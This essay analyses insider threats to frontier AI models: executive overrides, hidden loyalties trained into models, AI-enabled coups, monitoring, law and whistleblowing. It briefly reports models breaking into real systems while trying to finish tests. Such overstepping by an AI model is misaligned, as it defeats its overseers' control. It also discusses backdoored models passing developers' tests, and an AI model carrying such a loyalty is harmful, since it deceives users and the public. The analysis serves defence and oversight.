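False alarms are a serious problem because malicious insiders are rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined giving lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. Under the council's assumptions, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 0.5% of those who failed would be spies. Investigating everyone who failed would take a great deal of work and could damage many careers, and two spies would still have passed.

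Software that looks for unusual behaviour has the same difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it in their third level, together with spot checks on employees. But AI researchers often work at night, move enormous files and try things nobody has tried before, so it may be hard to define "unusual". If most of the alarms are false, staff may start dismissing the real ones, as reviewers at Anthropic did with warnings about faulty training environments.

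An alarm about a specific act should be much more reliable than an alarm about a person. For example, there is almost never an innocent reason for a server to load weights that nobody asked to release, and even an innocent case is a mistake that somebody should fix. Such an alarm also doesn't require the company to read employees' messages or guess at their state of mind.

The stricter personnel measures intrude far into private life. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list rules on international travel, reports about relationships, reviews of social media and searches on leaving the workplace. Their fifth level includes living quarters on site. These measures would burden some staff more than others, since a travel rule would affect someone with parents abroad more than a colleague whose family lives nearby. Staff could also come to resent being watched, creating the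 kind of grievance that monitoring is supposed to detect. A company can limit the harm by applying the strictest rules only to the few people who can change its most sensitive systems.

Mandatory holidays, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend at level 4, are easier to accept. When an operator is away, someone else does the job and may notice a false record or an unexplained program that the operator had been hiding. Mandatory holidays would not expose a backdoor that needs no attention, but they cost little and don't require suspecting anyone in particular.

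Support for staff is meant to resolve problems before they become motives. It can include regular conversations with a manager, help during illness or financial trouble, and a fair way to settle disputes. If Tian's account of events at ByteDance is true, a competent manager might have prevented the interference by settling the interns' quarrel over computing resources. One disputed account can't show how often support works, but a company has other good reasons to treat its staff decently.

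RAND suggests that companies might tell employees they will "aggressively prosecute" any tampering with sensitive systems, whether deliberate or negligent. This threat may deter someone planning sabotage, but it could also lead a careless operator to hide a mistake. For lost or stolen devices, RAND instead wants employees to be able to report the loss without blame. The same approach makes sense for mistakes that affect a model. A company can promise leniency to people who promptly report their own errors and still prosecute deliberate tampering.

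### Security against research speed

OpenAI's shared code repository shows why researchers and security staff disagree about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with its practices said anybody with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

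This arrangement lets engineers easily learn from colleagues, reuse their code and fix a fault that affects several projects. It also departs from the principle of least privilege. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the repository.

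OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain its models' weights or critical details. The report is also about who could read the code, and doesn't claim that anyone could change another team's project without approval. Read access still helps an insider who plans to tamper, for instance by revealing what a data filter screens for, but it is less dangerous than permission to change the filter.

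The case against tighter limits is that they slow research. Scientists who have to wait for approval before each experiment will run fewer of them, and those who can't see another team's results may repeat its failures. Safety research would suffer too, because much of it involves probing the newest models, which security teams most want to restrict. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in The Indian Express, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

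The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generally agreed that security was necessary and that strong security would bring these costs. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost in a particular organisation. A company may undervalue security because it bears the whole cost of delay but only part of the harm if someone alters its model.

Companies can also accept heavy security burdens when they want to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the security controls OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. These controls restrict models rather than employees, so the figure doesn't measure the burden of staff approvals, but it does show that a leading developer would accept a noticeable slowdown after a serious incident.

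How much staff time controls take depends largely on where a company puts them. In a made-up example, researchers make 200 experimental changes a week, two of which go into a public model, and each review takes an hour. Reviewing every change would take 200 hours a week, or five people working full time. Reviewing only the two that are released would take two hours. Researchers could then experiment freely on separate copies, as long as nothing they made could reach the public without review.

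A check at release isn't enough, because poisoned data may already have altered the model in ways the reviewer can't see. The company would also need to control changes to post-training data and graders. That would slow some researchers down, but far fewer than a rule covering every experiment would.

Weak security can also slow research. If Tian's former colleagues are right, the Goku team spent months debugging problems caused by sabotage, and a system that blocked unapproved changes to shared software might have saved most of that time.

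OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work. On 3 November 2026 it announced another "internal security sprint", according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Researchers from Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had recently claimed to have hacked into Anthropic, will help test OpenAI's defences. A sprint may find permissions that are too broad, but people change teams all year, so somebody has to keep removing access they no longer need.

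## Who checks the people in charge?

A second approver protects a model only if he can say no. When the chief executive makes the request, the approver would have to refuse the person who decides his pay and could fire him.

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny as insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the review meant to catch them. An engineer who wants to release a doctored model has to deceive the approver, but a chief executive could tell the approver that an important customer is waiting, choose a more compliant approver, or declare the change exempt. The log would then show a valid signature and a waiver from someone authorized to grant it.

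Few executives could retrain a model themselves, and staff would probably notice if the chief executive asked for permission to edit training data. Junior researchers work directly on the data and the weights, and they attract less attention. An executive who can waive a control is therefore most dangerous with the help of one or two engineers who know what to do once the control is gone.

A company needs some way to override its controls, because somebody has to act in an emergency. But most emergencies call for shutting a model down or going back to an approved version. A company could let one executive do either alone and still require independent approval for anything new. It could also send every waiver to the board. If executives grant only a dozen a month, a board member could read them all.

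Some ordinary security measures make this problem worse. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting the work on data filters between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few people who do understand it.

### A model loyal to its maker

Banerjee and Aarne worry that if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, the head of the leading company would face unprecedented temptation, or pressure from others, to give its models a secret loyalty. The models could then run influence operations that shape public policy, or act as agents for the executive's private interests.

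Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, take the argument as far as the seizure of a state. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The heads of an AI project could build in hidden loyalties, for example in military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep for themselves superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Only the hidden loyalties necessarily involve tampering, and the argument about them needs four premises:

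1. Institutions will give AI models work that matters for political power.
2. A leader can have a loyalty trained into a model with the help of very few people.
3. The loyalty will survive the tests that the developer and its customers run.
4. The model will be capable enough to act on the loyalty without giving itself away.

Governments are buying AI, and Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But a government can buy software for logistics or analysis without letting it control weapons, and it can still decide how much control to give AI.

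The argument assumes that the tests are weak, and they are, at least for modest loyalties like the ones Lamerton and Roger planted. Questioning rarely exposed those. Inspecting the training data works better, but an executive might be able to exempt a dataset from inspection.

The most doubtful premise is that the model could carry out such a scheme, since Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot yet do so. The break-ins that developers disclosed in summer 2026 make their view less reassuring, but those models were trying to finish a test, which is much simpler than secretly serving one person for months in situations nobody planned for.

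Customers can also make a hidden loyalty less useful. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have government employees use one company's model to check the work of another's. A chief executive who had corrupted one model would then control only part of the work, and a rival's model might expose the corrupted one.

### How many people would have to know?

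Secrets are harder to keep when more people share them. For example, if each person who knows about a plot has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, three people would keep the secret 73% of the time, but 20 people would keep it only 12% of the time and 50 people about 0.5% of the time.

The true figure could be much lower than 10%, because a leader would choose accomplices for their loyalty. But the calculation leaves out colleagues who find the evidence by accident, as the Goku team at ByteDance reportedly did.

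The executive doesn't have to tell everyone who helps what the model is for. Developers often train models to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour and test their detectors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) calls these models model organisms, and Lamerton and Roger's disloyal models are an example. An engineer asked to build another one might reasonably take it for safety research. The executive would then need only one knowing accomplice, to replace the real model with it.

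Automation further reduces the number of people a plot needs. In September 2026, Reuters reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude was leading a quarter of the work of building the company's next AI models. People still supervise that work. But if AI systems eventually wrote the training examples, ran the training and checked the results, a plot that once needed 20 people might need three. On the figures above, its chance of staying secret would rise from 12% to 73%, unless the AI systems refused to help.

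Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen's fraud is the closest parallel to a backdoor. Its cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The company sold such cars for years before outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

The Volkswagen case shows that a company can keep a deception going for years even when a team of engineers is involved. It also shows the value of testing a product where its maker doesn't expect a test. But all three companies were after money, and we know about them because they were caught. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often an AI executive would try to gain political power, or how often such an attempt would succeed.

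### Company policy or tampering?

A definition of integrity that rules out only unauthorised changes doesn't distinguish company policy from tampering by the people in charge. A chief executive who openly tells staff to make a chatbot more cautious about medical advice is setting policy. Most people would call it tampering if he used the same authority to secretly have the chatbot praise his business interests.

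Banerjee and Aarne's definition rules out "secret or unauthorized modifications", but they admit that the boundary is unclear in practice. News organisations have editorial policies, social media companies moderate what users post, and many employers restrict what staff may say. In their view, human organisations have already blurred the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty.

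Secrecy is also an imperfect test, because developers have good reason to hide the details of a filter from people who want to get around it. A better test is probably whether anyone independent of the executive knows about the change and can object. A filter hidden from the public but visible to the board and an outside auditor would pass. The February 2025 line in Grok's prompt that shielded xAI's owner from criticism is harder to classify, because anyone could read it but xAI hadn't announced it.

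A written standard for the model's conduct makes the comparison easier. Anthropic publishes one, which it calls a constitution. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. These include suspicious behaviour by insiders and training data that doesn't fit the constitution. Examples that taught a model to favour the chief executive would not fit, whoever had ordered them. But the person who had to act on that finding would probably work for the chief executive.

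### What developers leave out of their security plans

Anthropic has been unusually open about which insiders its security doesn't cover. It says that on 14 May 2025 it excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". "Sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic has used it for insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard therefore doesn't cover many of the people best placed to alter a model.

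Anthropic said the threats that motivated the standard didn't warrant protection against either group. Its main concern was that large numbers of people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that works for everyone was a more likely route to that than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk.

This argument is reasonable for theft but doesn't work for tampering. One employee who alters a model can affect everyone who uses it, so the small number of capable insiders is much less reassuring. Anthropic also considered sabotage when discussing automated research, but by AI systems rather than employees.

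In 2025 Anthropic argued that protection against sophisticated insiders wasn't needed. It later gave a different reason for not providing it. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company wrote that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is more ambitious about executives. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, developers restrict misuse of internal models by staff "up to and including the company's CEO". By then, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with maximum access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe, including by modifying a model. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations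 on its own.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less specific language. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" level, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this principle but finds the details vague or missing. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that changes were coming.

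Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes measures for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. An executive who ordered a secret change to a model would be a different problem, because the model would be doing what a human had trained it to do.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how secure these companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which shares an author with Delaney's report, puts leading developers at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels. To support its criticism of their security, it lists lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, including a misconfigured publishing system that revealed a model early and the accidental release of source code. It also credits Anthropic with some fourth-level measures, such as allowing only approved software to run. Its overall rating is an informed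 opinion, because it doesn't score each company against RAND's requirements.

That figure may also be too high where insiders are concerned, because RAND's third level is meant to stop them, while Anthropic's own standard does not cover those with the most access.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to deal with what developers do with models inside their own buildings.

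| Rules | In force | Duty | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and report on that risk regularly | Which safeguards to adopt |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Substantially the same as in California | Which safeguards to adopt |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The duties it helps developers meet began on 2 August 2025 | Protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models | Whether to sign, and much of how to comply |

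The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws call for a report every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". Delaney and colleagues explain that developers must follow the plan they publish, but New York, like California, sets no minimum standard for it. A company can therefore comply by following a weak plan.

SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. This should make them think about a rogue engineer, but it is less useful against a chief executive, who could claim to have authorised the modification.

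The European code mentions insiders more directly, but Delaney and colleagues find it less clear whether the underlying AI Act covers purely internal use. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to show that it complies with the Act. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could reveal that a company isn't following its plan. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its plan wouldn't assess whether the plan itself was weak.

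Criminal law is an uncertain deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne believe that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when an insider works for a foreign government. In other cases, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them. An executive with the power to approve changes to the model would presumably have an even stronger defence.

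### Reporting means, motive and opportunity

To fill the gap left by these laws, Delaney and colleagues have proposed that developers report insider risk under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation.

"Means" covers what an insider could do with help from an internal model. A developer would compare that model with public ones, for example by testing how much each helps with dangerous biology. It would also test whether the internal model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff.

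Motive covers how the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how often staff break security rules, and how many people its insider-risk programme has flagged. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class vetting can't eliminate the risk, and consider foreign agents especially hard to catch.

Under opportunity, the developer would report roughly how many people can use each internal model, retrain it or access its weights, and how many can use helpful-only versions. It would also describe its monitoring, approval rules and the results of simulated insider attacks.

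If the company judged that a new model had invalidated its earlier safety argument, it would send the regulator a new argument within 14 days. The company would have to include the strongest objections to its conclusion and explain any evidence it left out. If it refused to count the users of its helpful-only models, it would have to explain why.

Delaney and colleagues want the part about insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing what the monitors look for or how the company vets its staff would help a malicious insider evade both. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of simulated break-ins.

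Confidentiality has a drawback when the possible wrongdoer is an executive. The public and most employees couldn't tell whether the annex was accurate, and the people who wrote it would report to the executive. Checking it would then fall largely to the regulator, and Delaney and colleagues warn that reporting is only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess it. Some figures, such as whether 40 or 400 people can retrain a model, could probably be public without helping an attacker.

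The proposed list also leaves out how many people can waive a control and how often they do so, which are the most important figures for checking executives. A company might report that every release needs two approvals without mentioning that its chief executive skipped the rule six times that quarter.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's policy sets out a fairly detailed system of review but still leaves much of the power with the company's leaders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what the company will do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint board members. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing its risks with those from other companies' models.

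Anthropic also aims to have outside organisations publish a critique of each report within 30 days of receiving it. These reviewers may not have a financial stake in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve them. But outside review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. Anthropic says the trust has had the power to require a review since April 2026.

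A reviewer with access to a developer's private material can still disagree with the developer in public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This doesn't mean METR found the risk to be high.

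Reviewing a report is still a limited check on an executive, who is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty in it. An evaluator embedded in the company could see more, for example by reading the waivers, tracing a randomly chosen released model back to its approved data, or asking an engineer why a training run was repeated. Whether this works depends on who can remove the evaluator and whether the evaluator may report outside the company.

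Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a chief executive could probably abandon these checks.

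Every reviewer with real access also becomes an insider. Someone could bribe or impersonate them, or exploit their mistakes. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised people reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. That same year, models attacked real companies through open internet connections in environments that an outside testing company had built.

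Developers can reduce this risk without shutting reviewers out. Reviewers need to read logs and test models but have no reason to edit either, so read-only access removes the most direct way to tamper. Anthropic also allows different reviewers to see different sections of a report. This limits what any one reviewer could leak, but makes it harder to notice when a claim in one section contradicts evidence in another.

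### Public prompts and staff who speak up

Publishing a system prompt lets anyone review it, as Grok's users did, and an executive can't easily order the public to ignore what they find. But a published prompt doesn't show what is in the weights, so a leader who wanted to hide a loyalty would train it into the weights instead. The company could also publish one prompt and run another. Attestation from the server could rule that out if outsiders could check it.

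Employees can see much more, and they may be the only people who know that an executive gave an improper order. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and gives the board a quarterly summary. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief executive, who is the more obvious concern.

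SB 53 handles this better. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. The channel is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so a data engineer who came across doctored examples might not qualify.

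Legal protection doesn't remove the financial pressure to stay quiet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion in October 2025, an average of $11 million each. Someone who still holds that much stock could lose a lot of money if their report caused a scandal. Reporting may also achieve nothing, which is what the OpenAI employees say happened when they warned executives about poor monitoring.

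Staff can report only what they can see. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share its fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. Other staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Restricting access should make spying harder, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that a report was missing something.
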